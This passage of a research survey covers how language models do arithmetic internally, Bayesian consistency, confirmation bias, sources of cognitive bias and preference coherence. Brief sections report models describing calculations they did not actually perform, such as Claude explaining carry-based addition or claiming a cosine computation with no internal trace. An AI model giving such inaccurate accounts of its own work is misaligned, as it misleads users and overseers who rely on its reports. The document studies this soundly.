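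Binz's networks are the closest to language models in how they adapt to a new task. Their weights stay fixed after training, so they adapt only through the examples they read, much as a language model does with examples in a prompt. But the toy networks receive the relevant quantities as numbers, while a language model has to extract them from the text of a problem. A language model can also write out the calculation step by step before answering. The theory of learning to infer applies much less in that case, because it concerns answers that come straight from a learned mapping.

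Researchers could adapt the urn experiment into a direct test for large models by fine-tuning two copies of one model on equal numbers of correctly answered probability questions. One copy would get questions in which only the priors vary much, and the other would get questions in which only the evidence does. If the copies then weighted priors differently on the same new questions, imitation of people could not explain the difference, because both copies learned from the same human text before fine-tuning.

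## What circuit studies show about how models compute answers

A language model that completes "226 − 68 =" with 158 may have subtracted, remembered the answer, or reached it in some other way. To find out which, researchers look for the model's circuit for the task, the smallest set of connected parts that carries out the computation.

Transformers consist mainly of attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at a single position. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. Because the outputs are added, researchers can remove or replace one and leave the others in place.

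Ablation removes a part's contribution by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many prompts. Activation patching replaces the part's activity with its activity on another prompt. For example, a researcher runs the model on "21 + 17 =" and stores the activity of every part, then runs the model on "226 − 68 =" with one part's activity swapped for the stored version. If the probability of 158 falls and that of 38 rises, the part carries information that affects the answer.

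A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. They typically explain 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

### How Llama3-8B gets from 226 − 68 to 158

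Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, applied these methods to GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. All four models are old now, and the newest date from 2024. Each prompt contained one operation on two numbers from 0 to 300, with no instructions or examples.

When Llama3-8B solves an arithmetic problem, its first MLP adds information about each number separately. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8. Attention heads then copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. The answer first becomes readable there around layer 16 of 32, and MLP neurons in the later layers produce it.

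This circuit reproduced 96% of the model's performance, but a circuit can score highly on this measure and still answer wrongly. The measure divides the right answer's logit, the score that a model converts into a probability, by the highest logit of any answer. For example, a circuit that gives the right answer a logit of 24 and a wrong one 25 scores 0.96 before a correction for the baseline.

About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to score highly on this measure. Nikankin and colleagues found that most of these neurons work like if–then rules. A neuron responds when the numbers fit a pattern, such as a range, a remainder or a particular digit, and many neurons then raise the logits of the answers that fit. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one such rule. It counted a match when the rule predicted at least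 60% of the prompts that most activated the neuron, so some of the matches are rough.

When a model computes 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to digit patterns, such as a 5 in the tens place of the result, or to properties of one of the numbers, such as 226 being even. Neurons that respond to only one of the numbers often pass information to later layers instead of raising the logits of particular answers.

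None of these rules picks out 158 alone. An invented example with three of them shows how they can do it together. Suppose each rule adds 4 to the logit of every number from 0 to 999 that fits it:

| Answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Has 5 in the tens place | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 70% |
| 168 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 1.3% |
| 156 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1.3% |
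| 258 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1.3% |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0004% |

An extra 4 in the logit multiplies an answer's probability by about 55, so 158 is by far the most likely answer even though each rule also supports dozens of wrong ones. The real model has far more rules, and their effects are uneven. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

### Removing the rules

If this account is right, removing a rule should mainly reduce accuracy on the prompts it applies to. In the invented example, removing the tens-digit rule leaves 158, 168 and 178 tied. When Nikankin and colleagues knocked out all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 points on the relevant prompts, and by less on others. The remaining rules often still produced the right answer.

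They also used the numbers in each prompt to predict which neurons the model would need, and removed those neurons. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons that belonged to irrelevant rules. This is the best evidence in the paper, because with a mistaken list of rules they would have removed the wrong neurons.

Under this mechanism, the model could make errors because too few rules apply to a question or because the rules support the right answer too weakly. In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. The neurons' total support for the correct answer was only slightly lower in the wrong cases, so weak support probably explains just some of the errors. Near misses such as 168 should also be more common than distant ones such as 300, but the comparison did not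 cover which wrong answers the model gave.

Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, starting from the earliest saved version that was good at arithmetic. Its rules developed gradually, and removing them lowered accuracy at every stage. They found no sign of the switch between methods that happens in grokking.

### A rough size and a last digit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, computes 36 + 59. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that uses 30 million units, called features, which are more specific than neurons. They then traced which features affected which others as the answer was computed.

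The model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One added a number near 36 to a number near 60 and estimated a sum near 92. The other used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. This method gives the exact answer whenever the rough estimate is less than 5 away from it.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the trace showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic separately, as training adjusted its weights.

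The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in texts that contain no plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes, it helped predict that one starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. It also helped predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. A memorised list of sums written with plus signs would not work in these texts, so even a rule this narrow can apply in quite varied contexts.

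These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The substitute features also don't match the original model perfectly, so the researchers test the main steps by intervening in the model itself.

### Networks that add by rotation

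In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all possible addition problems modulo 113. It learned to answer nearly all the others correctly, and they found that it does so with a general algorithm.

The network adds numbers in the way that one adds hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network places the numbers on several circles, and on circle k each step of 1 turns the hand by 360k/113 degrees. It combines the two angles with standard trigonometric identities and gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to

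cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is highest when c is the right answer. It then adds up the scores from the different circles.

The main network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One circle would not be enough, because on circle 14 a candidate that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer's 1. With all five circles weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and that candidate scores 1.4.

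Removing these five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the network's outputs with the formula's, and the loss on new questions fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This is strong evidence for their account of the algorithm, since an incomplete account would normally make the results worse.

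Results from a network trained only on modular addition may not apply to models that learn from general text, but Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found similar circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. These models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together form a "generalised helix". For 36 + 59, adding on the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, 5, and adding on the circle with period 100 gives 95.

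To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the model's activity for the first number to the helix's nine coordinates and patched that into a run on a different sum. At the best layer, patching in the helix raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full activity and 3.09 for a polynomial curve. They could not isolate the algorithm's central step, which turns the helices of the two numbers into the helix of their sum.

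### Are these rival explanations?

Nikankin's group and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and reached what look like opposite conclusions. Part of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a last-digit rule, but its response also repeats every 10 numbers, so it fits an account in which the model adds by rotating around a circle of 10. The two accounts differ on whether the neurons together cover every sum evenly, as rotation would, or leave gaps.

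The tests also differed. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and added instructions to the prompt, and GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right. In the other study, which used numbers up to 300 and no instructions, it got 23% right. A model could use a fairly systematic method for small numbers and a much patchier one for larger numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that rotation may be only one of several methods the models use.

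A formula that fits a network's activity well doesn't prove that the network uses the corresponding algorithm. Some small networks learn to do modular addition with an algorithm called the "pizza" instead of the "clock". *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each algorithm's formulas explain 81% of the variance in artificial outputs built to follow the other. Training settings can also change which algorithm a network learns, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes, so a result from one network may not hold for another.

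Ablation, which removes parts of a network, can also mislead, because a backup path can make an important part look unimportant. Nikankin and colleagues also relied on human judgement. They chose the types of rule by looking at plots of neuron activity, and some of the neurons they couldn't classify may follow patterns that people don't recognise.

### Reasoning in two steps

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The model could have reached the same answer by learning a direct association between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

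Swapping the state changed the answer to the new state's capital, which is good evidence of a real intermediate step. A direct path from Dallas to Austin was also active. The same model can therefore use a sound inference and a shortcut on the same question, so finding one does not rule out the other.

In a medical example with a similar structure, the prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check. Features for pre-eclampsia, which the prompt did not mention, became active and led to the answer "visual disturbances". Suppressing them changed the answer to decreased appetite, which would point to a gallbladder problem. In a harder case, the researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing two diagnoses or just naming a symptom that goes with both.

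Newer models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Most circuit methods explain the choice of a single token, and Barez and colleagues say that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is still hard to isolate. The Dallas result shows that a model can take two steps internally, but a long written solution can involve thousands of such computations, each depending on text that earlier ones produced.

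### Predicting orbits without a law of force

Researchers can also test what a model has learned by giving it a related task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions in new solar systems.

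They then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a smaller data set, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The model's predictions for our own solar system were poor. They next fine-tuned the model on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

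The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the model could hardly infer it from positions. This may explain why the model's forces had the wrong size, but it explains less well why three formulas left out distance, since the distances were in the data. Fine-tuning could also have failed to use something useful that the model had learned. The experiment didn't trace any circuits, so its results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

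Results from the board game Othello suggest why such a model might fail. Vafa and colleagues took models trained to predict moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had errors but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. The original training had rewarded the models for predicting moves, and a model can treat two boards with the same legal moves alike with little or no loss on that task. Treating them alike becomes a mistake when the model is asked which player has more pieces.

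### Is a bag of rules irrational?

Arithmetic determines the right answer to a sum but not the method for computing it. Using many weak rules is not a fault in itself, and the rotation algorithm also uses them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes trained two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among frequencies. The vote clearly separates the right answer from all the others, which no single frequency does.

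In the rotation algorithm, the same equation governs every circle, so each circle gives its highest score to the right answer for every pair of numbers. In the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe, some neurons fail to respond to numbers that fit their own rule, and nothing ensures that other neurons make up for these failures. This second mechanism is closer to a shortcut, because it may work well on sums that are common in training and fail on others.

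A model's arithmetic can also violate coherence. Anyone who accepts that 226 − 68 = 158 should accept that 158 + 68 = 226. But in Llama3-8B, roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to that operation, so the two answers come from partly separate sets of rules. The model gets 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right, so if its errors were independent, it would get at least one answer wrong in about 7% of such pairs.

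The model's bag of heuristics can reasonably be defended as a response to limited resources. Carrying digits from right to left is sequential, which suits a transformer's fixed depth badly, while the model can work out the answer's rough size and last digit at the same time. This shows that parallel rules suit the architecture, but the bag of heuristics may still not be bounded-optimal, since other weights might do better overall. Nikankin and colleagues suspect instead that models may settle on simple strategies early in training and then keep reinforcing them.

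### Written steps and calculators

A model that writes out its work can solve a problem in steps instead of all at once. It can add two 20-digit numbers one column at a time, writing down each carry, so that each step is a small sum of the kind its rules handle well. Each step must still be reliable, because an error in any column makes the sum wrong. If each column is right 99% of the time, the whole sum is right about 82% of the time. At 99.9% per column, that rises to about 98%.

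A model's written steps help only if the later computation uses them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a model that found the square root of 0.64 by first finding the square root of 64, and features for that intermediate step were active inside it. When the model had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of that calculation.

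A model with a calculator does not need its own rules for subtraction, but it still has to choose the right operation and copy the numbers correctly. The circuits that do this may be a similar mixture of general steps and shortcuts. In the cab puzzle, the calculator can work out 12/29 only if the model includes the base rate in the calculation.

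## Tests of language models for bias and inconsistency

Circuit studies need access to a model's weights, and they explain its answer one token at a time. Most researchers who test language models for irrationality look only at the models' output. They usually give the models puzzles from psychology and count the wrong answers, which requires a known correct answer. When the answer is not yet known, such as whether a particular government will fall next year, researchers can still check whether a model's beliefs about it change in a way that probability theory permits.

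### The martingale test

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that a patient has a certain disease, and orders a test. The test is positive for 80% of people who have the disease and 20% of people who don't. It will come back positive with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and by Bayes' rule the doctor's belief will then rise to 0.24/0.38, or 63%. Otherwise it will fall to 0.06/0.62, or 10%. Before the result arrives, the doctor's expected future belief is

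0.38 × (0.24/0.38) + 0.62 × (0.06/0.62) = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30

which is exactly the present belief. The same holds for any test and any starting point:

E[belief after | belief before = p] = p

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. A doctor who expected the test to raise the probability on average would have a reason to raise it straight away. The belief may change a lot, but its starting value should not help anyone predict the direction of the change.

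Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, apply a version of this idea to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. They imagine a drug trial with 100 patients. Halfway through, the company asks a language model to fill in the 50 missing results. The order of the patients carries no information, so the model's prediction for patient 51 should equal its average prediction for patient 100. If the predictions drift as the model generates more patients, it is learning from data it made up.

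In the simplest experiment, models from 2020 to 2023 read 50 flips of a biased coin and continued the sequence. Over 25 more flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, they strayed more often. Small lapses add up, since a model with a 1% chance of departing from the Bayesian calculation at each flip has a 22% chance of departing at least once over 25 flips and a 63% chance over 100. When the data came from a bell curve instead of a coin, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on short continuations.

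Falck and colleagues' conclusion that in-context learning is not Bayesian is a little too strong, because their test assumes a learner who knows that order doesn't matter. A model trained on text has seen many sequences in which order does matter, and a Bayesian who suspected a trend could reasonably make different predictions for flip 51 and flip 100. The doctor's rule doesn't need the assumption that order is irrelevant, because it concerns a belief about one fixed fact.

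### Beliefs that harden during reasoning

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested beliefs of this kind. Their models reasoned in writing (a "chain of thought") about forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed at each stage, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a straight line:

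change in belief = β₁ × (belief before) + β₀ + error

The Martingale Score is the slope β₁, which should be about zero for a Bayesian. A slope of 0.1 means that, on average, a belief of 0.8 moves up by 0.06 more per step than a belief of 0.2.

The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4, all from 2024 or early 2025. With chain of thought, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. Telling the models to think critically barely reduced the average slope, from 0.075 to 0.072. Debate between two copies of a model arguing opposite sides seemed to work better, at least for forecasts, where 12 of the 18 slopes were slightly negative and none differed significantly from zero.

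A positive slope doesn't always mean bad reasoning. Suppose a model's first estimates are too close to 50%, so that events it rates 60% likely happen 80% of the time. Good reasoning should then raise a 60% estimate and lower a 40% one, which also gives a positive slope. Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings are less of a concern, because a first rating that is too high by accident tends to be followed by a lower one, which reduces the slope.

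The link between entrenchment and accuracy counts against the generous reading. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. For forecasts with chain of thought, their fitted line gives a Brier score just below 0.25 at a slope of zero and above 0.25 at a slope of 0.04. More entrenched setups therefore forecast worse, though even the better ones scored little better than answering 50% every time. He and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as causal, but their evidence is a correlation across setups, with statistical controls. They did not establish the link for paper reviews, possibly because acceptance decisions are noisy.

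### Guessing a hidden rule

People can also entrench a belief through the evidence they choose to collect. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8-10-12 gets a yes, and could keep trying similar triples without discovering the mistake. Trying 1-2-3, which doesn't fit the guess, also gets a yes and exposes the mistake. Only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule. For every test that fitted their current guess, those six had made 1.79 that contradicted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

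Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave this task to 11 language models from 2024 and 2025, with a range of hidden rules and up to 45 turns. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without written reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model made more fitting tests than contradicting ones, and the ratio of contradicting to fitting tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72.

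Jhaveri and colleagues report that two prompts taken from research on people raised average success from 42% to 56%. One asks for a triple that is opposite to the last one in some respect, and the other asks the model to look for two complementary rules at once. The 42% and 56% figures match the averages for the six models that reasoned at length. The other five averaged 19% without either prompt, 25% with the "opposites" prompt and 13% with the "two rules" prompt.

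The ratio is an imperfect measure of bias. Qwen3-32B found more rules with its reasoning mode on (41% against 33%), although its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that a test that fits the guess can be the right one. If the guess is "positive numbers" and the rule is "prime numbers", 4-6-8 fits the guess but gets a no, which disproves the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their rules are generally broad. But one of their examples requires three primes, which only about one in 500 of the allowed triples satisfies. Testing cases that fit the guess is a heuristic whose success depends on how broad the rules tend to be.

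The researchers also fine-tuned models on examples of well-chosen tests, so that they no longer needed the prompt. Qwen3-8B nearly tripled its success rate after training on the prompted outputs of Qwen3-32B, and the fine-tuned models lost at most 2 points on a standard set of maths problems. The small model therefore already had the capacity to test its guesses better, which makes it hard to call its original habit bounded-optimal for this task. A version of the 8B model trained on its own prompted outputs also improved on difficult competition problems. When told that its answers were wrong and given five more tries, it eventually solved 60%, compared with 33% for the original. The gains for the 32B model were too small to distinguish from chance.

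### Where the biases come from

Developers usually train a language model in at least two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict a huge body of text, and fine-tuning then teaches it to follow instructions. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested which stage produces cognitive biases. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both their own and each other's instruction data, and ran each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds.

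Each model was scored on 32 biases by comparing its answers to a neutral question and a loaded one. To measure anchoring, for instance, the models were asked what share of a budget to allocate, with or without first being asked whether it should be more than 74%. A score of 1 means the full human-like bias, 0 means none, and −1 means the reverse bias.

Itzhak and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. They measured how well the models fell into groups using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining and 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. The newest of all these models dates from early 2024.

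Pretraining scores higher in this comparison, but 0.104 still indicates a loose grouping. Fine-tuning also mattered more than the headline result suggests. Before fine-tuning, both models scored close to zero on one of the biases, the tendency to judge a valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Afterwards, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most models kept the direction associated with their pretraining. Pretraining therefore seems to have set the direction of this bias, and fine-tuning seems to have made it appear.

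These results do not settle whether the models copied human errors. In this experiment, "pretraining" covers everything that differed between OLMo and T5 before fine-tuning, including architecture, size and training text. Even if the text alone were responsible, the models could have copied human mistakes in it. The text also determines which kinds of question are rare, and a network with limited capacity tends to do worst on those, as the urn networks did. Either kind of error would come from pretraining and could survive fine-tuning.

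The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) cites Itzhak and colleagues for the claim that models inherit biases from errors in human language. This claim goes further than their experiment, which did not establish the mechanism. The survey names two other sources of bias. In transformers, each token can draw only on earlier ones, which can make a model sensitive to the order of information whatever its training data. Training on human ratings can amplify the raters' biases.

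Some researchers look for biases that a model would be unlikely to learn from reading. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tests for the illusion that a useless treatment works, which people typically acquire from experience. The researchers gave three models from 2024 lists of 20 to 100 patients in which recovery was equally common with and without a drug, and asked how effective the drug was. On a scale where 0 was correct, GPT-4o mini gave an average of 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33. The models' answers were no more accurate for invented drugs than for real ones, so the models weren't just relying on what they knew about real drugs.

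This is weak evidence against copying, because the internet contains many accounts from people who took a remedy and felt better. It may not be good evidence of an illusion either. The drug was ineffective in every list, so a model that answered 50 every time would look biased, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid the ends of a scale. Lists in which the drug worked would show whether the models were responding to the data at all.

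A better experiment would pretrain models from scratch on millions of computer-generated case notes about fictitious diseases, in which doctors see symptoms, state a probability and later learn the diagnosis. In one version of the notes the doctors neglect base rates, as people do. In another they follow Bayes' rule. In a third they give base rates too much weight, a mistake people make less often. The patients and diseases would be the same in all three, and the researchers would train both small and large networks on each version.

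If networks trained on the correct notes still neglected base rates, they could not have copied the error, and extra capacity should reduce it. If they neglected base rates only when the doctors did, and overweighted them when the doctors overweighted them, copying would be the better explanation, and larger networks should copy the doctors more closely. Real models may well neglect base rates for both reasons. How much each reason contributes would depend on how often human text contains the error, which experiments in the invented world would not measure.

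Human ratings are easier to experiment on. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns scores r that predict their choices:

P(person prefers response 1) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

β represents how reliably people choose the higher-scoring response, and developers usually keep it fixed. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) lower β for comparisons that a language model rates as likely to reflect a cognitive bias. If two responses start with equal scores, a comparison with β = 0.1 pushes the scores apart a tenth as strongly as one with β = 1.

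Horter and colleagues tested this on artificial ratings that favoured the biased response three times out of four. Models trained with the adjusted β were significantly less likely to prefer biased responses than models trained without it. Training on biased ratings can therefore make a model biased, and discounting those ratings reduces the effect. Measuring how much of the bias in existing chatbots came from their raters would require real ratings.

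### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

If limited capacity causes inconsistency, more capable models should be more consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported this for preferences. They gave 23 models, all available by early 2025, pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to say which it preferred. The researchers asked repeatedly, in both orders, and then looked for utilities that would explain the answers:

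P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the average utilities of x, y and z are 2, 1 and 0, and the two variances in each comparison add up to 1. Then x should be chosen over y 84% of the time, y over z 84% of the time, and x over z 98% of the time. The better such a model predicts the answers, the more coherent the preferences are.

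The fit improved steadily as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x). A model choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

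However, one departure from the usual standards grew with scale. Larger models discounted future money more hyperbolically, as people do. Under hyperbolic discounting, the value of a sum falls with delay t like 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.1 per month, $1,500 in a year is worth $682 now, so a model that discounts this way takes $1,000 today instead. If both payments are put off by five years, the $1,500 is worth $183 now and the $1,000 is worth $143, so the model prefers to wait for the larger one. When the five years are up, it will choose the $1,000 again. Mazeika and colleagues stress that hyperbolic discounting gives more weight to the distant future, but it also makes plans inconsistent over time. The same trend would also appear if models copied people more faithfully as they grew.

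In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that earlier claims of coherence may have been overstated. They took 100 of the same outcomes and made each into a "ladder" by writing three worse and three better versions of it. One ladder runs from a person feeling a flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person being happier than ever before.

MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, an online presentation of the study by the researchers' lab, reports that models picked the better of two rungs 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly. The models did much worse when they compared each rung with a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator from death. The better the rung, the more often a model should choose it over the alligator, but the choices followed this pattern without a single drop in only 59.5% of cases. GLM-4.5, for example, became less likely to choose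 the person's happiness over the alligator when the happiness increased from mild to ordinary.

The difference between the two results makes sense, because the wording shows which of two rungs is better when they are compared directly. Comparing each rung with an alligator instead requires the model to value the rungs on a common scale, and small errors in doing so can reverse the order of neighbouring rungs. Most of the 500 original outcomes are presumably further apart in value than neighbouring rungs are, so similar errors would rarely create a cycle among them.

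Some of the drops may also be noise, so a low score can result from indecision as well as incoherence. In the alligator example, the researchers ran 20 trials per rung. If the true chance of choosing the ladder option rose steadily from 20% to 80% over the seven rungs, random variation would still produce about one drop per ladder on average. Most ladders would then fail the test even though the underlying preferences were perfectly ordered.

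Larger models didn't reliably score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.1% in one setting and 76.0% in another, while GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% and 41.3%, behind the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%. Turning on written reasoning generally raised scores, and training after pretraining apparently did too: the base version of GLM-4.5 scored 10.1%, compared with more than 70% for the finished model. The newest models tested in the studies discussed here are Opus 4.6 and the GPT-5.4 family, and no study tested a model from the second half of 2026.

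### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reached a less flattering conclusion about scale. They asked the same model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias and variance, as in the formula that explains why simple rules can predict well. Here, though, the variance comes from repeated attempts by one trained model instead of from different training samples. Their measure of incoherence is

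variance / (bias² + variance)

A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. A score of 1 means that the errors are pure scatter.

Because this is a share of the error, it can rise while a model gets better in every respect. Take two imaginary models that answer 100 questions, each with two options. The figures use squared error, where a wrong answer costs 2:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
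|---|---|---|
| Questions always right | 60 | 88 |
| Questions always wrong | 20 | 2 |
| Questions right half the time | 20 | 10 |
| Bias² | 50 | 9 |
| Variance | 10 | 5 |
| Incoherence | 17% | 36% |

The stronger model is less erratic in absolute terms, but it has got rid of its consistent mistakes even faster.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that made the models reason for longer. Those questions were harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were substantially more incoherent in attempts longer than the median than in shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same. Long reasoning may be a symptom of incoherence rather than its cause, since a model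 whose reasoning has gone wrong could write more while trying to correct it.

Larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors on easy questions and slightly more incoherent errors on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The rise in incoherence with size was clearer in an artificial task, where transformers learned to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. Larger transformers reduced their bias much faster than their variance. The paper also includes a survey in which one group ranked people, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group judged their coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent, but the survey measures only impressions.

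Hägele and colleagues therefore predict that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for this is thin, because every task they scored in this way had a known right answer, and they believe that none had a badly specified reward. They also note that if the training objective is wrong, the resulting bias could come to dominate as the other errors shrink.

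### How both findings can hold

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al.) and *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al.) disagree less than they seem to about whether scale brings coherence, because the first averages away much of what the second measures. Suppose a model prefers x to y in 70% of attempts. Pooling the attempts gives a clear preference for x, which may fit perfectly into a consistent ranking, but a single attempt will give the opposite answer 30% of the time. Hägele and colleagues found the same effect when they averaged several answers from o4-mini. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same.

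Mazeika and colleagues present each pair in both orders and pool the answers, which also hides any tendency to choose whichever option comes first. A model that always answers "A" appears indifferent between the two outcomes, even though the outcome it picks depends entirely on the order.

The tasks differ as well. Choosing between two short descriptions takes one token, while fixing a bug can take dozens of actions, each of which can go wrong and affect the next. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models also made more coherent errors than smaller ones. A capable model could therefore have stable preferences on average, make few mistakes, and still fail at a long task in a different way each time. The pooled ranking shows what the model tends to favour, but the variance matters to someone who relies on a single run.

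### Are longer answers a rational use of effort?

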